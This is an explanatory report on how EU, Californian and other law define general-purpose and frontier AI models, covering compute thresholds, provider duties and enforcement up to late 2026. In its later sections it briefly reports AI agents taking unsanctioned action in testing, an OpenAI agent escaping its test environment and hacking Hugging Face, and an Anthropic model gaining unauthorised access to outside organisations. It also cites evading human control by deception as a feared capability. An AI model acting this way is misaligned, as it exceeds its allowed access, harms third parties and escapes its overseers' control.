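# General-purpose and frontier AI models in law: definitions, thresholds and the division of responsibility

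## What are general-purpose and frontier AI models, and why do laws single them out?

A general-purpose AI model can competently do many different tasks, such as translating a contract or writing software, and businesses can build it into many products. A frontier model is one at or near the most capable of its time. The models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT are general-purpose, and the most capable of them are also frontier models. Until the early 2020s, lawmakers who dealt with AI mostly wrote rules for its uses, such as credit scoring by banks. Since then, the European Union, South Korea and California have passed laws that also regulate the most capable models themselves, usually identifying them by the amount of computation used to train them.

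### Models, systems and training

Nearly all of these models are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic. A network's behavior depends on its parameters (or weights), which are billions of numbers. A computer, not a programmer, adjusts them a little at a time during training until the network's outputs score well on some objective.

Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed existing definitions in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* and proposed that "AI model" should mean the trained parameters and the architecture, which specifies how to compute with them. An AI system consists of one or more models, an interface that takes inputs and delivers outputs, and the configuration that connects these parts. For example, ChatGPT is a system, and GPT-3.5, which powered it in early 2023, is a model.

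The line between a model and a system is harder to draw than this example suggests. Sun and colleagues asked, for each part of a chatbot, whether the system needs it to produce outputs, whether training changes it, and whether it usually stays fixed after release. For the weights, the answer to all three questions is yes. A system prompt, the standing instructions that a business puts before every conversation, can change a chatbot's behaviour a great deal, but it is text with no trained parameters, so it belongs to the system. A database that the chatbot consults also belongs to the system.

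Courts and regulators have already faced this problem. In the Chinese AlienChat case, which Sun and colleagues discuss, a court convicted the developers of a chat application of producing obscene material. It blamed them rather than the developer of the underlying model because it found that components of the application had led the model to produce the material. In Italy, by contrast, the regulator's concern was with the model's training. The data protection authority banned ChatGPT in 2023 over the personal data that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3.5. OpenAI got the service restored by adding disclosures to it, but these did not change the model, which may already have absorbed the data.

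Developers train a model in stages. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes pre-training, in which a language model usually starts with the simple objective of predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text and computer code. This training produces surprisingly broad abilities, but a pre-trained model is still awkward to use because it continues text and does not reliably follow instructions.

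Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as good answers to questions. It makes the model a more useful assistant but a worse imitation of the text it first learned from, since it now produces less of the offensive language in that text. Reinforcement learning uses scores instead of examples. The model attempts a task many times, and each attempt is scored, for example by whether code passes its tests or whether human raters prefer a reply. Training then strengthens whatever led to the high-scoring attempts.

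Two more terms concern how abilities spread from one company to another. An open-weight model has parameters, or weights, that anyone can download, run and train further. Its developer cannot withdraw copies that people have already downloaded. Developers of closed models keep the weights on their own or rented servers and let customers send requests. Distillation means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. The smaller model can gain much of the larger one's skill with a fraction of the computation.

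### How to estimate training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one arithmetic step such as an addition or a multiplication. For language models a rule of thumb gives a fair estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations training takes per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition. Passing the error back through the network to work out how each parameter should change takes about four more.

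Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is a little under two-thirds of 10^25 FLOP, the level above which EU law presumes that a model is among the most capable, and about a sixteenth of the 10^26 FLOP threshold in California's law. The same model would reach the EU threshold if trained on about 24 trillion tokens. The formula can also be used to estimate the amount of training data from compute. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines for model providers gives 10^23 FLOP as typical for a model with one billion parameters and a large dataset, which by the formula implies about 17 trillion training tokens.

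The estimate needs care with newer designs. In a "mixture-of-experts" model, only the parameters used to process each token count. Reinforcement learning also uses compute to generate the model's attempts, and the formula leaves this out. Researchers dispute how well compute tracks danger, but it is a practical measure because a developer can work it out before training begins.

### The supply chain

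Several businesses may stand between the chips used to train a model and the person its output affects. Recruitment is a convenient example because it can involve all these businesses' roles.

| Role | What it does | Example in recruitment |
|---|---|---|
| Chip and cloud suppliers | Make the processors and rent out data centres | A cloud company rents computing power to an AI laboratory |
| Model developer | Trains the model | The laboratory trains a general-purpose language model |
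| Modifier | Changes the model by further training | A specialist firm fine-tunes it on CVs and job descriptions |
| System builder | Builds a product on the model | A software company adds an interface and instructions, and sells the result as a screening tool |
| Deployer | Uses the product in its own work | An employer runs its applications through the tool |
| Affected person | Bears the consequences, often without having seen the system | An applicant gets no interview |

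In practice, the chain from developer to deployer is often shorter. OpenAI both trained GPT-3.5 and built ChatGPT. A bank that downloads an open-weight model, fine-tunes it and uses it on its own staff is the modifier, system builder and deployer. Many system builders don't modify the model and only send requests to the developer's servers.

These parties know very different things. The employer knows what the job requires but cannot see the training data. The laboratory knows the training data, but *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) points out that builders of a base model need not know how or why anyone will fine-tune it. To narrow this gap, EU law requires model developers to give documentation to those who build systems on their models.

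### Why the model and not only its uses

Lawmakers had little reason to regulate older AI models separately from their uses. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) notes that traditional machine learning needed a new labelled dataset and a new model for every task. Even within one task, a model could be unreliable. One that found brain tumours well in scans from one medical centre did markedly worse on similar scans from another. Regulating tumour detection in effect meant regulating the tumour-detecting model. But a general-purpose model has no single purpose, so it fits poorly into a scheme that assigns risk by purpose.

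Another argument for singling out these models is that some faults originate in the model itself. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, argue that training establishes a model's dangerous capabilities, that every system built on the model inherits them, and that nobody can detect them by examining a single application. Their example is whether a model can generate sexual imagery of children. The developer determines this through its choice of training data and its safety tuning, and the imagery can then appear wherever the model is used. Copyright raises a similar problem, because only the developer knows what it copied into the training set.

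Anderljung and colleagues, writing mainly about the most capable models, gave three further reasons. Dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly and escape notice. Developers cannot reliably prevent misuse of a model once it is widely used. Models also spread quickly, for example through open release, to people who can remove the safeguards. In 2023 this was largely a forecast, and the group said that existing models did not yet appear to pose the severe risks they had in mind. There is now more evidence. In July 2026, according to Schwab and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported nineteen events across ten evaluation runs in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems and people. These events happened during testing, before any particular commercial use was in question.

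None of this shows that rules on models can replace rules on uses. A model has to be put into a system before it does anything, and the system builder knows the setting and has controls that the model developer lacks. The AlienChat court reasoned along these lines. Lawmakers still disagree about how much to regulate models and how much to regulate uses. Most have placed few duties on model developers. Schwab and colleagues examined twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer and found that none outside the EU requires model developers to evaluate their models.

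### How the category entered EU law

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for an AI Act sorted AI systems by the risk of their use. It would have banned some, put strict requirements on "high-risk" ones and left most of the rest alone. The Commission's current *AI Act* overview lists CV-sorting software and credit scoring among its high-risk examples. The proposal had no separate category for systems without a particular purpose.

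The Council, which represents the member states' governments, at first meant to exclude such systems from the law's scope. Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) describes a November 2021 draft under which placing a "general purpose AI system" on the market would not by itself trigger any duty. Whoever put the system to a high-risk use would be responsible for it.

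Six months later, the French presidency of the Council deleted this exclusion in its draft of May 2022, the Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022). If a general-purpose system might be put to a high-risk use, its provider would have to meet many of the high-risk requirements and help the businesses building on it to comply. But a provider could avoid all these obligations simply by excluding high-risk uses in its instructions, provided it did so in good faith. Small and medium-sized companies were exempt.

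The definition in that draft was looser than the modern one. It covered systems meant for "generally applicable functions", such as speech recognition and translation, so a program that only transcribed speech could qualify. "General" meant that many products could use the function, not, as it does now, that one model had many abilities.

The common position that the Council of the EU adopted on 6 December 2022 would apply certain high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems, but a later implementing act would specify how, according to its *General Approach on AI Act* (2022). OpenAI had released ChatGPT six days earlier. By January 2023 the service had an estimated 100 million monthly users, and the European Parliament, which had not yet fixed its own position, turned its attention to the model behind the chatbot. It took up the term "foundation model", which Stanford researchers had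 introduced in 2021 for models that learn from broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* press release, the mandate that two committees adopted in May 2023 would require providers of foundation models to assess and reduce risks and register in an EU database. Providers of models that generate content, "like GPT", would also have to publish summaries of the copyrighted data they had trained on.

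The Council therefore came to the final negotiations with rules for systems, and the Parliament with rules for models. A compromise text of 28 November 2023, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), combined the two under a new name, "general-purpose AI models". It set limited duties for all such models and further duties for those with "systemic risk", identified partly by a compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP, ten times the figure in the final law. France and Germany wanted much lighter rules, as the International Bar Association's *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act* recounts, and the subject was among the most controversial in the talks. The negotiators reached a deal in the second week of December 2023, after a session of about 36 hours. The Act appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July 2024, according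 to the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act* timeline.

### Foundation, general-purpose, frontier

"Foundation model" and "general-purpose model" both describe breadth. "Foundation model", the older term, emphasizes what others build on the model, while "general-purpose model", the EU's term, emphasizes the range of tasks it can do. The two terms refer to much the same things, and the *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) gives them a single definition. "Frontier" describes a model's position relative to the best. Schwab and colleagues treat frontier models as a subset of general-purpose ones, and a general-purpose model need not be near the frontier. For example, GPT-3.5 can still do the same range of tasks as it could in 2022, though it is now far behind the leading models.

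Anderljung and colleagues instead defined frontier models by danger, as highly capable foundation models that "could have dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety". Their examples of such capabilities include letting a non-expert design and make a new biological weapon, and evading human control by deception. They chose "could" because many of the precautions they proposed have to be taken before anyone knows what a model can do. They excluded narrow models, even dangerous ones, because they thought more targeted laws would suit them better. One such model was a drug-discovery system that researchers had already used to search for poisons, obtaining over 40,000 candidate molecules.

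"Frontier AI Regulation" acknowledged that its definition of frontier AI was too imprecise for a regulator to apply, and suggested that a very large amount of training compute could serve as a first marker. California's legislature later used compute to define a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The definition does not require the model to be dangerous.

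The choice between defining frontier models by rank and defining them by danger matters more as time passes. A model that can help an amateur make a pathogen can still do so after ten better models have been released. It therefore remains a frontier model under a definition based on danger, even after it no longer qualifies under one based on rank.

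## When is a model general-purpose under the EU AI Act?

The EU AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform many distinct tasks. The European Commission expects a model to meet this definition if it was trained using more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language or turn text into images or video. Developers can check the compute threshold far more easily than the definition, but the definition is legally binding, and models sometimes meet one but not the other.

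### The wording of Article 3(63)

Under Article 3(63) of the Act, a general-purpose model must show "significant generality" and be "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks". The Act does not specify how much generality is significant, how many tasks make a wide range or how well the model must do them. It also gives no way of counting tasks, so translating contracts from French and from German might be one task or two. It is hard to see what "generality" adds, since a model that does many distinct tasks well is already general in the ordinary sense.

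The word "capable" is more useful because it makes ability the test. A company that sells a broad language model only as a recipe assistant still has a general-purpose model. The definition also mentions self-supervision, in which a model learns from raw data without human labels, as in next-token prediction, but only as an example. A model that acquired its range of abilities through another kind of training also counts.

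The definition also requires that other businesses could build the model into a variety of systems or applications. This excludes very little, since even a model that only transcribes speech can be used in phones, cars and courtrooms. The condition concerns what is possible, so a model still falls under the definition if its developer lets nobody else build on it.

Finally, the article excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. Recital 97, one of the explanatory passages that precede the Act's articles, describes the exclusion more narrowly, as covering only models used for the "sole purpose" of such work. A laboratory that is testing an unreleased model and also using it to write code for the company's products could therefore claim the exclusion under the article's wording but not under the recital's. The exclusion also depends on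 what counts as placing a model on the market, which in the Commission's view can include some uses inside a company.

### Models, systems and versions

Article 3(66) separately defines a general-purpose AI system as one that is based on a general-purpose model and can serve a variety of purposes, either directly or as part of other systems. ChatGPT is an example. A CV-screening tool built on the same model is not, because it has only one purpose, but the model remains general-purpose and the model's provider keeps the associated duties. Recital 97 follows the usual distinction between model and system, treating the user interface as part of the system.

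The Act does not define "AI model" on its own, which leaves open when an updated model becomes a new one. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) treat the large pre-training run and everything the same provider later does to the model, including fine-tuning after release, as the life of a single model. A new pre-training run would start a new model. The provider therefore writes one set of documents per model and keeps it up to date. Other rules apply when a different company modifies the model.

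### The 10^23 FLOP criterion

The same guidelines set a threshold for training compute. The Commission considered it unfeasible to list the capabilities that a general-purpose model must have, and wanted a test that small developers could apply cheaply. It started from recital 98, under which models with at least a billion parameters, trained by self-supervision on "a large amount of data", should count as general. The recital does not specify how much data that is. Using training compute avoids this problem because compute is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by data, so a single threshold can cover both.

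The resulting "indicative criterion" is that the model's training used more than 10^23 FLOP and that the model can generate language, as text or speech, or generate images or video from text. The Commission counts computer code as text. It chose language because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and it thought no other type of output gave models such a wide range of abilities. It acknowledged that image and video generators are usually narrower, but included them because they can produce such varied content.

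For this purpose a developer counts only the computation that directly updates the model's parameters. Generating synthetic training data can also count when the question is whether a model has passed the Act's 10^25 FLOP threshold for the most capable models. Estimates may be off by up to 30%. A developer that doesn't want to count parameters and tokens can work from its hardware instead:

training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak operations per second × share of peak speed achieved

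The Commission puts the peak speed of an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, at 989 trillion operations per second. At half that speed, a thousand H100s perform 10^23 FLOP in about 56 hours, so developers much smaller than the largest laboratories can train models that meet the criterion.

### Why the figure rose tenfold

Three months earlier, in April 2025, the AI Office's working paper *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* had proposed a threshold of 10^22 FLOP, which it justified by the compute that developers typically used for models with one billion parameters. By the rule of thumb for language models, a model of that size reaches 10^22 FLOP at about 1.7 trillion training tokens and 10^23 FLOP at about 17 trillion. The Commission therefore raised the amount it treats as "a large amount of data" for such a model tenfold.

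The Commission explains this in a footnote. The draft had relied on four reference models, but non-commercial groups had trained some of them purely for research, and the Commission decided that these did not represent the models the Act was meant to cover. It dropped two small language models, trained with 3 × 10^21 and about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, and added six other models. The eight models on the final list range from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. For six of the language models, the Commission also gives the amount of training data, which ranges from 3.3 to 36 trillion tokens, so 17 trillion is a reasonable middle value.

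However, the criterion does not always match the description in recital 98. The largest model on the list, with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, seems to meet the description comfortably but falls short of the criterion at 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. The smallest has only 600 million parameters, too few for the recital, but meets the criterion at 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens.

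One of the estimates also looks wrong. The Commission estimates 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP for a model with one billion parameters, based on chip hours and an assumed half of peak speed. By the rule of thumb, that much compute would imply about 108 trillion training tokens, three times as many as for any other model on the list. More likely, the chips ran well below half of peak speed or spent much of their time on something other than ordinary training. The choice of 10^23 doesn't depend on this one model, but the example shows how much the results of the two permitted methods can differ.

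### Models in and out of scope

A model that meets the criterion is still not general-purpose if, "exceptionally", it can do only a narrow set of tasks. A model can also be general-purpose without meeting the criterion, if it can do the required range of tasks. The Commission's examples show how it would apply these exceptions.

| What the model does | Training compute | Meets the criterion? | General-purpose? |
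|---|---|---|---|
| Generates text after training on broad internet text | 10^24 FLOP | Yes | Probably |
| Generates text but lacks a wide range of abilities | 10^22 FLOP | No | No |
| Transcribes speech | 10^24 FLOP | Yes | No |
| Reads text aloud | 10^24 FLOP | Yes | No |
| Sharpens images, or fills in missing parts | 10^24 FLOP | Yes | No |
| Composes songs from prompts and lyrics | 10^24 FLOP | Yes | No |
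| Makes sound effects, with some poor-quality speech | 10^24 FLOP | Yes | No |
| Plays chess or video games | 10^24 FLOP | No | No |
| Models weather or physical systems | 10^24 FLOP | No | No |

Each "no" in the last column assumes that the model can do nothing else. A transcription model that could also answer questions about the audio would need to be reassessed.

The criterion requires an image model to work from text. An image sharpener works from another image, so it should fail, but the Commission oddly treats it as meeting the criterion and then excludes it as too narrow. This appears to be left over from the draft, which counted any model that could generate images. The draft also gave a model trained only on code as an example of a narrow model. The final version omits that example, so the status of specialist coding models is uncertain.

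The Commission accepts that a model that draws whatever a user describes can perform a wide range of distinct tasks, but treats the song generator, which composes whatever song a user describes, as having only one task. Both models make one kind of thing with endlessly varied content. The guidelines give no principle for separating them, and neither does Article 3(63), because it doesn't explain what makes tasks distinct.

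### Does a compute figure settle the question?

A chess model and a chatbot can each take 10^24 FLOP to train, so compute doesn't measure how many skills a model has. In the table, the compute figure excludes only the small text generator. The output half of the criterion excludes the chess and weather models, and the exception for narrow models excludes the other specialist ones. Both the output half and the exception require a judgement about breadth, which the compute figure was supposed to make unnecessary.

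Distillation causes errors in the other direction. Even under the broader count that applies at 10^25 FLOP, a developer may leave out the compute used to train the larger model that the smaller one learned from. A distilled model could therefore have broad abilities and stay under 10^23 FLOP. The exception for capable models below the threshold would then cover it, but someone would first have to notice how capable it was.

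The Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". An alternative is to test models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks. In April 2025 the AI Office thought benchmarks too immature for this purpose, and the final guidelines only leave open their use in future. For now, the compute threshold works best as a screening rule. Most developers can use it to judge with little effort whether their model is probably general-purpose, but doubtful cases still depend on the wording of Article 3(63).

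### How much weight the guidelines carry

In the draft, passing the threshold created a rebuttable presumption that a model was general-purpose, and falling short created the opposite presumption. The law firm Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) points out that the final version no longer mentions presumptions. The threshold is now an indicative criterion, which only tells developers what the Commission is likely to think, whereas a presumption would put the burden of proof on whoever disputed it.

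The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models, and it has said it will base enforcement on the guidelines, so a developer that ignores them risks an investigation and a court case. The guidelines also constrain the Commission somewhat. In *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005), a case about cartel fines, the Court held that when the Commission publishes rules on how it will use its discretion, departing from them can breach principles such as equal treatment. A company with a model well below 10^23 FLOP can therefore rely on the figure to some extent, but the guidelines also include an exception for unusually capable models.

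The guidelines also concern only the AI Act, so a court deciding a damages claim under other EU law cannot simply apply them. The Commission can amend or withdraw them by itself, but the 10^25 FLOP figure is in the Act, so changing it requires a delegated act.

The threshold was still 10^23 FLOP in 2026. The download page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) offers only the version of 18 July 2025. *EU AI Act News* (2026), from the law firm Mayer Brown, gives 2026 dates for the guidelines, but these seem to be a mistake, since it describes the same threshold.

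### What a provider has to do

Article 53 places four duties on the provider of any general-purpose model:

- Keep technical documentation on how the provider trained and tested the model and what the evaluations found, and hand it to the AI Office on request.
- Give businesses that build systems on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits and to meet their own legal duties.
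- Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes detecting and respecting opt-outs by rights holders who do not want their works mined for data.
- Publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content, using the Commission's template.

Under Article 54, a provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it before placing a model on the EU market. None of these duties requires the provider to show that the model is safe, and only providers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce risks.

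The technical documentation also covers energy consumption. European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, closed an inquiry into this subject in October 2026 and encouraged the Commission to fulfil the Act's aims for energy data (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data*, 2026).

### The open-source exemption

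Providers of free and open-source models do not have to keep the technical documentation, supply information to system builders or appoint a representative. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a training-data summary, since releasing a model's weights reveals little about what went into its training. The exemption does not apply if the model has systemic risk.

To qualify for the Act's open-source exemptions, a provider must publish the model's weights, its architecture and information on its use, including its capabilities and limitations. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. The European Commission regards a licence as too restrictive if it allows only research or non-commercial use, or requires a separate agreement once a product passes a certain number of users. It accepts proportionate safety terms that forbid uses that would pose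 a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights.

The provider also may not make money from access to the model. It loses the exemption if it charges companies while letting academics use the model for free, offers the model only on its own website with paid advertising, or, in most cases, requires users to provide personal data. It may sell optional support or a premium version as long as the model itself remains free. Many business models built around open weights therefore fall outside the exemption, even when developers can download the weights for free.

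### Dates

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025 to models placed on the market on or after that date. Providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply. They do not have to retrain a model if that is impossible, or reconstruct records of its training data if the burden would be disproportionate, but they must disclose and justify the gaps.

The Commission treats a provider's own updates as part of the same model, so if a company keeps improving a model released before August 2025 without a new pre-training run, the 2027 deadline apparently applies to the improved versions too.

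In 2026 an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed many of the Act's rules on high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028. According to Mayer Brown, the timetable for general-purpose models did not change.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission could not enforce the duties during the first year they applied. On 2 August 2026 it gained the power to demand information, evaluate models, require changes or a recall, and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million maximum applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million. Refusing an information request is also punishable, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

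The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests showed the Office expected providers to have already checked their models against the criteria for general-purpose AI and systemic risk, drafted their documentation and appointed any representative they needed. The Office also expected them to have either signed the Code of Practice, a voluntary set of measures for complying with the Act, or found another way to comply. Mätzler adds that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their additional duties. The Office also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and reports from system builders.

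The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), from the Spanish technology site TIC's en la Web, reports that there were more than thirty recipients. It says the copyright questions were aimed especially at companies that had stayed out of voluntary talks with the AI Office or had not published a training-data summary. If that is right, the Commission began partly with publicly visible failures.

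The safety questions followed two incidents that summer. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Citing Euronews, Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that the AI Office sent requests to both companies after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesman had warned on 11 September that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models".

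*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked both companies for more detail on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. Several civil society groups and two members of the European Parliament urged EU leaders to let the Commission move on to evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also wanted the EU to be able to verify what providers declare, including how much compute they use. Verifying compute would also help in applying the 10^23 FLOP criterion, which depends on each developer's own estimate.

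The procedure for fines is not yet final. In October, Rijo (2026) described draft rules in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* that would give the Commission five years to impose a fine. Any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years.

Bot Mutiny notes that legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers the summer's incidents at all. The research exclusion in Article 3(63) is one possible ground for doubt. If the model behind the escaped OpenAI agent was not yet on the market and the company was using it only for development, it was not legally a general-purpose AI model, however capable it was. The Commission could reply that a model's lifecycle starts with pre-training and that providers of the most capable models must manage risks throughout it. But that definition of the lifecycle comes from the guidelines, while the exclusion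 is in the Act itself.

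## When does EU law treat a general-purpose model as a systemic risk?

The EU AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as a systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider of a systemic-risk model must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. By early December 2026 the Commission had apparently neither changed the threshold nor publicly designated any model.

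### Two definitions that depend on each other

Article 3(64) defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. The European Commission confirms in its guidelines that this level is not fixed and expects it to change as capabilities increase.

Article 3(65) defines "systemic risk" as a risk that is specific to high-impact capabilities and can spread at scale across the value chain. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

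The definitions are partly circular. A model belongs to the systemic-risk class if it has high-impact capabilities, and a systemic risk is one specific to those capabilities. The Commission therefore need not show that a model is dangerous before the extra duties apply. On a literal reading, a harm that much weaker models can also cause is not a systemic risk, however serious it is. Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the Act builds uncertainty into the law and makes systemic risk a flexible but uncertain category. The flexibility has some value because lawmakers in 2023 could not have listed everything later models might do. But a provider cannot tell from these definitions alone whether its model is covered, so in practice it looks at the compute figure.

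### The presumption above 10^25 FLOP

Under Article 51, the Commission is supposed to evaluate high-impact capabilities with suitable technical tools, including benchmarks. Its 2025 guidelines left those tools to later legislation. Until they exist, the presumption in Article 51(2) is the only general test that providers can apply themselves. Thresholds should be "strong predictors" of generality, capabilities and systemic risk, according to Recital 111 as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk. Whether the presumption's threshold of 10^25 FLOP meets that standard is disputed.

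A model below the compute threshold, such as a distilled one, still counts as a systemic-risk model as soon as it has high-impact capabilities. But the duty to notify the Commission depends on the compute threshold, so the Commission may have to find such a model itself.

The count for this threshold is broader than the count for the 10^23 FLOP threshold. As a general rule, the provider adds up all the computation that contributed to the model's capabilities, including the following items.

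| Counts towards 10^25 FLOP | Does not have to count |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers attack the model to find faults |
| Generating private synthetic data, including data the developer throws away | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training earlier models whose weights the developer merged or used as a starting point | Training a larger model whose outputs the new model learned from |
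| Any other computation that directly updates the parameters | Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during reinforcement learning |
| | Failed experiments that only taught the researchers something |

The treatment of discarded data can decide the result. Take again a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, which needs 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Suppose the model then writes 25 trillion tokens of practice answers, and its developer trains it further on the best tenth. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on one takes about six:

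generation: 2 × (7 × 10^10) × (2.5 × 10^13) = 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP

further training: 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (2.5 × 10^12) = 1.05 × 10^24 FLOP

The total is about 1.09 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the threshold. If the developer could leave out the answers it discarded, the total would be 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold.

The permitted error of 30% also matters near the 10^25 FLOP threshold. A provider that honestly estimates 8 × 10^24 FLOP may have used 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the threshold.

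### Notification and rebuttal

A provider must notify the Commission without delay, and at the latest two weeks after the model passes the threshold of 10^25 FLOP or the provider learns that it will. Developers reserve computing capacity well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before the large pre-training run begins. If the estimate is above the threshold, the two weeks start then, possibly months before the model is finished. If it is below, the provider has to keep monitoring its compute, including after release. In the notification, the provider gives the compute figure to two significant digits and explains how it was calculated.

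The provider can argue in the notification that its model is an exception, for example because the model lacks high-impact capabilities. It might support this with benchmark results, or with forecasts of them if training has not finished. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The Commission also considers how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold.

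A provider can instead concede that the model has high-impact capabilities but argue that it presents no systemic risk. The provider cannot rely on its safeguards for this, because the Commission treats them as ways of managing a risk that still exists. The guidelines give no example of an argument that would succeed.

Submitting arguments does not suspend the provider's duties. If the Commission accepts them, the duties end when it informs the provider. If it intends to reject them, it must first send a draft decision and hear the provider. After an acceptance, the provider must notify again if the relevant facts change substantially, and the Commission can still designate the model.

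The definition is relative to the most advanced models, so rebuttal should become easier as those models improve. A model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP could have been among the best in 2023 but be far behind in 2026. However, the guidelines describe rebuttal only as part of notification and do not explain how a provider that notified years ago could have an outdated model removed from the class.

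### Designation by the Commission

The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk, whatever its training compute. It can do so on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert", a reasoned warning from the scientific panel of independent experts that advises the AI Office. In either case it must take account of the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act:

- the number of parameters
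- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute
- the types of input and output, such as text and images
- benchmark results and other evidence of capabilities, including autonomy and access to tools
- reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high if at least 10,000 registered business users there have access
- the number of registered end-users

The last two criteria measure how widely people use a model. Article 51 allows designation for equivalent capabilities or an equivalent "impact", so a popular model might qualify without being one of the most capable. However, the definition of systemic risk requires a risk specific to high-impact capabilities, so the courts would have to decide how much weight to give a model's reach.

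After such a designation, the duties begin when the Commission informs the provider. The Commission can also designate a model whose provider failed to notify it, and the duties then apply from when the model met the condition for classification. The provider also risks a fine. A provider whose model was designated under the Annex XIII criteria can ask for reassessment after six months if it has new reasons, and again six months after each refusal.

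Article 52(6), as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. No such list appears to have been public by early December 2026, and there were no reliable reports of a designation or an accepted rebuttal. The Commission could have accepted a rebuttal without this becoming public, because it only has to list models that are still classified as having systemic risk. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the AI Office has worked mainly through technical discussions with companies, which may also explain why so little is public.

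### The threshold in 2026, and how many models exceed it

The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the Council can block. Article 51(3) requires it to do so when necessary to keep the threshold in line with the state of the art, for example after improvements in algorithms or hardware. The Commission can add benchmarks in the same way.

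The European Commission's *Article 51*, which shows the Act as amended up to 27 July 2026, still sets the compute threshold at 10^25 FLOP. In February, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) described an internal note that made reviewing the threshold a priority for the year but postponed work on the criteria for systemic risk. Two months later, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. No formal proposal seems to have followed by early December.

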